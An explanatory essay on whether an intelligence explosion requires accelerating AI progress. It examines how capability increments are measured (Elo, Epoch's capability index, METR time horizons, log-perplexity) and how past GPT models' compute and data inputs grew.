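# What counts as accelerating AI progress, and whether an intelligence explosion needs it

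## What the two terms mean and why they come apart

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and their abilities quickly rise far above the human level. Accelerating AI progress means only that each step up in what AI systems can do takes less time than the one before. An explosion could happen without sustained acceleration if progress jumped to ten times its old pace and then held steady. Progress could also speed up with every step and still be slow for decades. People often confuse the two ideas because they picture an explosion as a curve that keeps getting steeper.

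### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

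Good gave no rate of progress. He was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as clever as a person, because having children is an easier way to produce human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This is a guess about the cost of one step, and it leaves open how long the new machine would take to design its successor and whether the one after that would come any sooner.

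*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that Good leaves even the repetition implicit: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps build better AI, whether capabilities explode, the speed of progress is merely multiplied by some factor, or the gains soon fizzle out. Good's premises alone are compatible with all three outcomes.

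### The 2025 definition

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* in March 2025. A footnote in the paper gives the question of timing its own definition and contains three claims.

1. AI progress accelerates when each capability increment takes less time than the one before it. A capability increment is a fixed step up in what AI systems can do, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models.
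2. Past increments took exponentially growing inputs, meaning computing power, data and research labour. Acceleration would therefore need inputs that grow faster than exponentially.
3. An intelligence explosion could happen without acceleration, if replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster.

The second claim surprises newcomers because exponential growth already looks like acceleration on an ordinary chart. The table gives numbers for each kind of growth. All three quantities start at 1 and double in the first year.

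| Year | Linear (adds 1 each year) | Exponential (doubles each year) | Super-exponential (×2, then ×3, then ×4 ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls. A quantity that starts at 1 and gains 1 each year grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second, and 20% in the fifth. Exponential growth keeps the percentage rate fixed, so every doubling takes the same time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

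Let the columns stand for inputs, and suppose that each capability increment requires one doubling of them. (The real requirement is much higher, but the logic is the same.) Linear inputs deliver increments in years 1, 3, 7 and 15, so progress slows down. Exponential inputs, such as a laboratory's spending that doubles every year, deliver one increment a year for as long as the growth lasts. Super-exponential inputs have delivered nine increments by the end of year 5, three of them in that last year. Only this last case is accelerating AI progress.

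Human population is a real example of super-exponential growth. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) list its doublings from about 200 million people in the year 0. The first took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, even though each doubling added twice as many people as the one before. They stress that super-exponential growth is always just one part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the system nears some limit.

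Super-exponential growth can be more or less extreme. Suppose some measure of capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A raised to a power p. Growth is linear if p = 0 and exponential if p = 1. If p is above 1, growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model. Suppose, for example, that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The intervals of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on never add up to more than 24 months, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into two years. Growth can also be faster than exponential without being singular. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if A grows at the rate A × log(A), it outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. The factorial growth in the table's last column also stays finite. The paper's author doubts that anyone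 in the field expects a real system to reach infinity; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality some time before the date when A would become infinite.

### What grows: effective compute and the three loops

Computing power is the easiest input to count, but modern AI systems get more out of each unit of it than older ones did. Researchers therefore often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computing power, a laboratory that adopts it has ten times as much effective compute with the same chips.

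*Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For software, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Multiplying the two central figures gives effective compute growth of about fiftyfold a year. That figure is unreliable, because the software range alone allows anything from 10 to 250 times a year.

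The gain from a software improvement may also depend on the scale at which it is used. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer reduced the computation needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 computing operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Part of what looks like better software may thus be the same software used at a larger scale, so multiplying hardware gains by software gains is an approximation.

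Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could raise effective compute. In the software loop, AI systems develop better training algorithms, better synthetic data and other improvements that need no new chips. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of semiconductor companies, so that each chip does more. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chips. The loops run at very different speeds. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing new chip technology into factories takes many months, and building the factories takes years.

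A loop in which better AI makes better AI does not have to accelerate, as Davidson and colleagues show with a small example. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output. That adds 2 units, so inputs grow by 1%. Later the inputs have doubled to 400. To grow by 1% again they now need 4 new units, which takes 40 units of output at the same rate of reinvestment. If output has exactly doubled, growth stays exponential. If output has risen only to 30, the growth rate drops to 0.75%, and if it has risen to 50, the rate climbs to 1.25%. The feedback loop exists in all three cases, but it accelerates only if output doubles more than once when cumulative inputs double. The number of output doublings per doubling of cumulative inputs is usually written r, so the threshold for acceleration is r = 1.

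### Speed and acceleration

Forethought describes the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress using five features. Two concern the transition itself. Suddenness is how long the transition takes, which could be anything from months to decades. The initial speedup is how much faster AI-driven progress is at the start than human-driven progress was at the end. For software, the estimates Forethought collected range from 2 to 20 times, and it calls them very speculative. The other three features concern what happens once AI drives progress. Acceleration is whether the pace keeps rising, the peak rate is how fast progress ever gets, and the plateau is how far capabilities go before they reach effective physical limits.

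Forethought starts the transition when a 1% increase in the number of AI workers adds a tenth as much to the pace of research as a 1% increase in human workers, and ends it when the ratio passes nine tenths. It admits that these cut-offs are arbitrary. Read literally, the second means that a 1% increase in human workers would still add slightly more than a 1% increase in AI workers at the end, which is an odd point to say that AI has taken over. But the cut-offs do separate the initial speedup, which is measured across the transition, from acceleration, which we would look for after it.

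A jump in the pace of AI progress and an acceleration can each occur without the other. Suppose human researchers need 24 months for each capability increment. If automation causes a jump but no acceleration, progress becomes ten times faster and stays at that pace, so every increment takes 2.4 months. If it causes acceleration but no jump, the first increment after automation still takes 24 months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before: 21.6 months, then 19.4, and so on.

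After two years, the jump has produced ten increments and the acceleration has produced one. The accelerating pace takes 18 years to overtake the steady one. Its intervals add up to at most 240 months, so the number of increments in the model goes to infinity in year 20. Someone who expects AI to run into limits well before then should care far more about the size of the jump than about the curve's shape. There is good reason to care about the shape if you think the limits are very distant, or that the intervals would shrink by half each time instead of by a tenth.

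This is what Forethought's third claim means. Ten increments of progress in two years, where the old pace would have brought one, could transform a society even if the eleventh came no faster than the tenth. Whether that counts as an explosion is partly a matter of definition, and usage is unsettled even among the people who made the claim, since Davidson and colleagues describe a software intelligence explosion as rapid *and* accelerating progress. Modellers normally treat speed and acceleration separately. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses one parameter for the initial speedup and another, the returns to software research, to determine whether the pace then rises or falls.

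The example also shows a gap in the definition of acceleration. When the interval drops from 24 months to 2.4, one increment takes less time than the one before it, so every one-time speedup meets the definition once. The definition is useful only when applied to several consecutive increments under the same conditions. For forecasts, those are the increments after full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the research and engineering that improves AI.

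Something like a modest jump may already have happened. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The units are arbitrary, with the scale set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Among ordinary language models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A gain of 20 points takes three years and four months at the old rate and 17 months at the new one. If the new trend is a straight line, the next 20 points also take 17 months. Progress would then be faster but not continuing to accelerate, while training compute kept multiplying, as one would expect from the second claim. This reading assumes that 20 points near the top of the index represent as much progress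 as 20 points lower down. It also assumes the straight line, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that on any single measure several upward-bending curves fit well too.

Judging a claim about accelerating AI progress or an intelligence explosion therefore requires answering six questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. On what scale do two capability increments count as equal? A change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve.
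2. How much computing power, data and research labour did each past increment take?
3. On the chosen scale, have the intervals between increments been shrinking, or did the pace step up once and then hold?
4. After full automation of AI research, would each increment keep arriving sooner than the last, and for how long?
5. How large would the one-time speedup from automation be, whatever happens after it?
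6. Given those answers, how much speed, over how many increments, is enough to call the result an intelligence explosion?

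## Choosing the scale on which increments are equal

Suppose an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete as measured by how long a human takes, starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. Whether this counts as accelerating progress depends on what counts as one capability increment. If an increment is a doubling, each takes seven months and progress is steady. If an increment is one extra hour, progress accelerates, because the first takes seven months, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Once the system can handle a 40-hour task, each further hour takes about a week. People also describe progress as moving from hour-long tasks to day-long, week-long, month-long and year-long ones. Those steps multiply the time horizon by different amounts, so they take unequal times and don't get consistently shorter.

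| What counts as one increment | Months that successive increments take | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A doubling of the horizon | 7, 7, 7, 7 | Steady |
| One more hour | 7, 4.1, 2.9, 2.3 | Accelerating |
| The next unit of working time (an hour, then a day of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000) | 21, 16.3, 14.4, 25.1 | Faster, then slower |

All three rows come from the same curve.

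### What a change of scale does

On any one scale, increments arrive sooner and sooner exactly when the graph of capability against time bends upwards. Let x be capability on one scale and y = g(x) be capability on another, where g always rises, so that both scales rank AI systems in the same order. Calculus then gives

y″ = g′(x) · x″ + g″(x) · (x′)²

Here x′ is the speed of progress on the old scale, and x″ and y″ are the accelerations on the old and new scales. The first term on the right always has the same sign as the old acceleration. The second term comes from the change of scale alone, and it is zero everywhere only if g is linear, y = ax + b. So only linear changes of scale, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, are sure to preserve whether progress is accelerating. Taking a logarithm, which turns doublings into equal steps, can change it.

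If a nonlinear change g stretches the upper part of the scale, it can make steady progress look like acceleration, but any acceleration on the original scale remains on the new one. An upward bend is therefore better evidence of acceleration when it appears on the more compressed of two plausible scales. For example, if a time horizon is doubling faster, it must also be gaining hours faster, but it can gain hours faster without doubling faster, as the table shows.

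Trend breaks, dates at which the slope of a trend suddenly changes, depend less on the choice of scale than gradual bends do. If progress triples in speed overnight on one smooth scale, it triples on every other, because changing the scale multiplies the speeds just before and just after the break by the same number. This doesn't hold if the scale itself changes abruptly at some point, for instance where its builders joined an easy set of tests to a hard one. It also helps little when the data are too sparse to distinguish a break from a gradual bend.

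Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess to illustrate the problem. Researchers often report that chess programs improve only linearly, because they measure progress in Elo ratings. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and a gain of 100 multiplies them by about 1.8.

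If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points a year, and there are no draws, its rating rises in a straight line. Its odds of winning rise exponentially, from 1 to 1.8, 3.2, 5.6 and 10 over four years. Its share of wins rises from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85% and 91%, so the yearly gains shrink. Someone could truthfully call its progress steady, accelerating or slowing, depending on which of these they measure.

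### The candidate scales

The 2025 definition's own example, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, uses model generations as its scale. A new generation is whatever a developer decides to give a new number, and developers do not space their numbers evenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's models barely improved in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then made a huge leap by GPT-6.2. Release dates are no better as a scale, since a company can release ten small upgrades separately or combine them into one large one. A step between generations works well as a reference point ("a step as big as GPT-3 to GPT-4"), but someone still has to measure its size on another scale.

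If progress is measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, each increment is a tenfold rise. At the central estimate of fiftyfold growth a year, a tenfold rise takes about seven months, though given Epoch AI's uncertainty about software it could take anywhere from five to twelve. A more serious problem is that this scale measures inputs. If a tenfold rise in effective compute counts as one capability increment by definition, then increments also need exponentially growing inputs by definition, and acceleration just means super-exponential growth in effective compute. The scale therefore can't show whether a tenfold rise brings as much capability now as it used to. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might leave a system weak in fields where no algorithm can grade its answers, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable results.

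Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* starts from outputs instead. It combines benchmark scores by a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which is high if small differences in capability cause big differences in score. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test. On a benchmark with α = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the next three one-unit gains in capability raise its score to 73%, 88% and 95%. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, so a step on this index is much like a step in Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents.

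The spacing of models on the index therefore comes from the S-shaped curve assumed in the formula. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The fit allows some benchmarks to be steeper than others but assumes that they all follow the same basic curve. Benchmark designers also target tasks that the current best models do poorly on, so what the index measures changes as models improve. If most new benchmarks test coding, for example, the index gives more weight to coding at the top than lower down.

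ECI scores are also noisy. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision intended to give better-justified uncertainty estimates, and the uncertainty is large compared with a single point. Epoch AI sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at exactly 150 and estimates GPT-5.2 Pro, released 126 days later, at 155.07, with a range from 153.04 to 157.24. A five-point step therefore took about four months at the central estimate, and about three or seven months at the ends of the range. Two neighbouring steps would have to differ greatly in duration before anyone could be confident that the second was shorter.

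The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times humans on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system it fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. People normally count progress in doublings of this horizon, and few would want to count it in minutes. METR estimates the horizon at 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If every minute counted as an equal gain in capability, that one minor version would have added more capability than the whole history of AI before it.

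Doublings of the time horizon are not obviously equal either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon doubled every seven months, each increase would take about 23 months, and progress would be accelerating on Fithian's scale of difficulty even though the horizon trend was steady.

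The human times are uncertain too. METR found its own engineers to be about ten times faster than outside testers on some tasks taken from METR's code, so the length of a task depends on who does it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that a systematic error as big as the spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that counting failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. The doubling times move by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected from the rule about linear changes, because getting every human time wrong by the same factor shifts all the points equally on a logarithmic scale. But the doubling time could be wrong if the error grows with difficulty, for example because METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check this without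 more data from METR.

Estimates made before and after a test set is extended may not be fully comparable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists an original version from March 2025 and a version 1.1 with more tasks. For version 1.1, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of 33 models, and most of the new values lay within the old uncertainty ranges. It left out early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because running them would have required large changes to the software that lets models use tools. A trend from GPT-2 to the present therefore combines estimates from two slightly different test sets.

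A horizon also depends on the kind of task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's figures for real work inside the company. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long. Naam also finds that this gap is growing, which matters for acceleration because the speed of progress then depends on the kind of work. A constant gap would not matter, for the same reason that a constant error in human times would not.

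METR's newest measurements include a capability index, the MCI, in addition to time horizons (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new test set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, AI systems had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A system can improve a lot at checkable work and stay near zero on judgment, so the rise in its score on a single index depends on how the index weights the two. Unlike an hour, a point on an index has no everyday meaning, so a user has to relate it to something outside the index before calling two points equal.

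Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes it as a shared metric for comparing developers and informing safety standards. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques put that intelligence to use.

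*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Equal steps on this scale multiply that probability by equal factors.

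Log-perplexity is the most precisely defined of these measures, but perhaps the least clearly connected to what people care about. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. The measure also covers only pretraining. Reasoning at length makes models much better at mathematics without changing their perplexity, so GPT-5.2 could be far more useful than GPT-4 with a similar score. Different companies' models are hard to compare on this measure because each company splits text into tokens differently and trains on different data.

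Log-perplexity also cannot fall below zero, or in practice below the level set by the real unpredictability of the text, so equal steps must eventually run out even if capabilities keep growing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes OpenAI's data as 13 models tested on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase, with log-perplexity falling about seven times faster since February 2026. Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test set is small.

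### Growth that reaches infinity on every scale

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth is super-exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, but whether growth is singular usually does not.

Growth at the rate A × log(A) is super-exponential but not singular. If we measure log(A) instead of A, the same history is ordinary exponential growth, and if we take the logarithm again, it is a straight line. In the earlier example, a capability's doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. The base-2 logarithm of that capability is the number of doublings, which also passes every limit before month 24. Taking more logarithms doesn't remove the singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. If growth is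 singular on one measure, it is singular on every similar measure, and on the same date.

Measures that are not similar can disagree completely. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. Suppose a system does one-hour tasks and fails at 10% of them, and its failure rate then drops by two percentage points every month. Its success rate rises steadily from 90% to 100% over five months, while its mean time between failures goes from 10 hours to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite in the fifth month. The infinity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on these tasks. Better systems could still do harder tasks or do the same ones with less computing power. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from how one measures something.

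METR's time horizon resembles a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test set, however long the task. It might still lack creativity or learn from experience less well than a person does.

The invariance result gives little help in judging a record of AI progress. Whether growth is singular depends on its whole future course, and Ord stresses that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the curve. We can tell from a record whether the last few increments each took less time than the one before, but the answer depends on the scale.

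### The objection that general capability has no scale

There are two problems with measuring general capability. First, people disagree about what to measure. The computer scientist François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system with more skills could be less intelligent. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, a ranking would not determine the distances between them. A student who scores 80 on a French exam very probably knows more French than one who scores 40, but "twice as much French" has no clear meaning. If we have only a ranking, we can redraw any rising curve as a straight line by respacing the vertical axis, so the question of whether AI progress is accelerating has no answer.

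This seems right about general capability, but it does not apply to claims about a specific quantity, such as hours of human work or the probabilities of tokens, because these have real units. A claim like "the length of software tasks that AI systems can do is doubling faster than before" can be true or false whatever intelligence is. But that claim covers only software tasks.

One reply is to fix the scale in advance. Someone who commits in January to five-point steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index cannot switch to hours in December just because hours give a more exciting curve. Committing early prevents this cherry-picking, but the chosen scale may still be a poor one.

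Another approach is to use several scales and trust what they agree on. Epoch AI reports that its index and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024, but the two may not be independent evidence. Reasoning models arrived at about the time benchmark designers were producing many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which are what those models do best. A shared shift in what people test could produce the same apparent speedup in both measures. Agreement is much stronger evidence between measures that would go wrong for different reasons, such as a benchmark index and the pace of actual research projects.

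The third reply is to measure how useful AI systems are for AI research instead of their general capability. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into links. In the first link, a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index leads to more quality-adjusted research labour. Davidson thinks that a moderate recent rise in the index brought a large rise in this labour. If so, the labour that drives the loop can accelerate while the index rises steadily.

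Labour also has a more natural unit. In models of automated research, the AI workforce is often computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Ord objects that this describes an explosion of labour and leaves out researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. As with hours, one must also choose whether equal steps are fixed additions, such as another thousand researchers' worth of work, or doublings. Labour is still the preferable scale for an intelligence explosion where data exist, because the feedback loop runs through research labour, but it may be the wrong scale for claims about the wider effects of AI.

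### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down what the claim is for, and choose a quantity that matters for it. For a feedback loop in AI research, that is research labour. For the automation of office work, it is the time horizon on real office tasks, and for progress in pretraining it is log-perplexity.
2. Say what one increment is, in numbers, and why two of them should count as equal. "A doubling of the horizon, because human time rises steeply with difficulty" is a reason that others can dispute. "The next model" is not.
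3. Make the increment several times larger than the measurement error. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, one point is too small and ten points are reasonable.
4. Check that the scale has room for at least three more increments before it reaches a floor or a ceiling.
5. Keep the test set fixed, or run old and new models on both versions, and look for a seam wherever the trend seems to break.
6. Redo the calculation with the logarithm of the measure, or without the logarithm if the measure already has one. If the verdict changes, state it together with the scale: "accelerating in hours, steady in doublings".
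7. Compare the result with a second measure that has different weaknesses.
8. Do the first four steps before looking at the new data.

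## Counting what each past increment cost

Once we've chosen a scale, we can count the inputs each step took. So far, developers of language models have had to multiply their inputs to keep getting steps of about the same size. A laboratory that used 1,000 chips for one step and 10,000 for the next should expect to need about 100,000 for the one after that. With only 20,000, it would get less than a third of the way to that step.

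### Why equal steps take multiplied inputs

The evidence is clearest for pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes. They found that if developers pick the best model size for each budget, the loss L falls as a small power of the training compute C:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

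C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent is small, so the curve is very flat. To cut the loss by 10%, a developer has to multiply compute by a factor k such that k^(−0.05) = 0.9, which gives k = 0.9^(−20), or about 8.2. Each further 10% cut multiplies compute by 8.2 again, so one, two and three cuts take about 8, 68 and 556 times the original compute. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the original compute.

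One common explanation is that text contains a few very common patterns and a vast number of rare ones, and a model learns the common ones first. A fact that appears once in every billion words takes about a thousand times as much text to learn as one that appears once in every million, and it helps with far fewer predictions.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind changed the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been making models too big and giving them too little text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the text, with the same compute. Their formula also has a floor:

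L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 1.69 represents the inherent unpredictability of the text, and only the loss above 1.69 shrinks as models grow. If N and D grow in the best proportion, ten times the compute removes about 30% of that excess.

The floor affects how much compute an increment takes. For a model like Chinchilla, with a loss of about 1.94 by this formula, another 10% off the *total* loss would take tens of thousands of times the compute instead of eight times. If an increment is a fixed percentage off the part of the loss above the floor, each one takes the same multiple of compute, but if it is a fixed percentage off the total, the multiple rises steeply as the loss nears the floor. The 2020 rule has no floor, so it can only be an approximation that works when the loss is far above it.

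Developers still use such curves. Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers no longer follow the 2022 recipe closely. Patel and Han write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that leading developers train models on up to 100 times more text than the recipe recommends for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Their training compute therefore overstates the minimum needed to reach the same loss.

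### What the GPT models took

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Training data (tokens) | Compute cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 4 × 10^21 | about 9 billion | about $40,000 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 300 billion | about $2 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | about 10 trillion | about $40 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1 to 6 × 10^26 | not published | hundreds of millions of dollars |
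| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | not published | about $500 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | not published | not published |

OpenAI published GPT-3's compute and data but not GPT-4's, so the GPT-4 entries are outsiders' estimates. The token count for GPT-2 is Patel and Han's figure for OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that closely matches what OpenAI used. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The table's range assumes that each chip did about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

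From GPT-2 to GPT-3, compute rose about 75-fold and data about 33-fold. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute rose about 67-fold and data again about 33-fold. The two steps required nearly the same proportional increases, but GPT-3 came 16 months after GPT-2, while GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3.

So the 2025 definition fails on its own example of an increment, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took twice as long as the step before it. It also fails with other dates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, but that was still 26 months after GPT-3's release. And OpenAI didn't release the full version of GPT-2 until November 2019, so counting from then makes the earlier step even shorter.

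The delay came from slower growth in inputs. Training compute grew about 25-fold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and a little under fivefold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-2's final training run in 2019 cost about as much as a new car, and a company can spend fifty times that without much discussion. Raising spending from $2 million to $40 million requires more chips, engineering and persuasion. Compute grew faster in the first step partly because OpenAI was catching up with what it could already afford.

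The two steps were also probably unequal. METR's original time horizon estimates were about two seconds for GPT-2, nine seconds for GPT-3 and five minutes for GPT-4. The horizon therefore doubled about twice in the first step, at 7.4 months per doubling, and about five times in the second, at 6.5 months per doubling. By this measure progress didn't slow down, and GPT-4 was a bigger step. The example fails to illustrate acceleration mainly because model generations are a poor scale for measuring progress.

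After GPT-4, the version numbers stopped tracking compute. Until then, each GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that trend. OpenAI instead built it with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5.

### People, and ideas that get harder to find

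Companies rarely publish how many people work on a model, so research labour is harder to count than chips. Author lists give a rough idea. The GPT-2 paper had six authors, the GPT-3 paper had 31, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 credited more than 250 people. The lists follow different rules (GPT-4's includes people who worked on safety testing and deployment), but more generous crediting alone is unlikely to explain a fortyfold increase.

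Economists have found the same pattern in older industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the number of researchers producing it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That rate held roughly steady for four decades, but by the end the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to achieve it as in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that means each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

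Bloom and co-authors estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. A steady percentage rate of improvement has therefore required an exponentially growing research workforce.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart, such as Moore's law, does not show how much research effort had to grow to sustain it. If the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the doublings would have come more and more slowly. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Each doubling in Moore's law required 14 per cent more researchers, a much smaller increase than the 70-fold rise in compute per model generation. Bloom's team also measured research done by people, whose number cannot rise quickly just because the last project went well.

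### From the price of an increment to the growth of inputs

We can now derive the claim that acceleration needs super-exponential growth in inputs. Suppose that each capability increment multiplies the inputs required by a factor b, and that inputs grow exponentially at a rate g, so that after t years they stand at e^(gt) times their starting level. The next increment arrives when that multiple reaches b. Setting e^(gt) = b and solving for t gives the wait:

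wait = ln(b) / g

The formula doesn't depend on how many increments have come before, so if b and g are constant, the tenth wait is as long as the first. The waits shrink only if the input's growth rate, g, rises, and that is super-exponential growth by definition.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that a step the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently required a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a round number at the low end of current estimates, each step takes three years (10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000). For a step to take two years, effective compute would have to grow about 32-fold a year, the square root of 1,000.

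| Wait for a 1,000-fold rise | Growth in effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 times a year |
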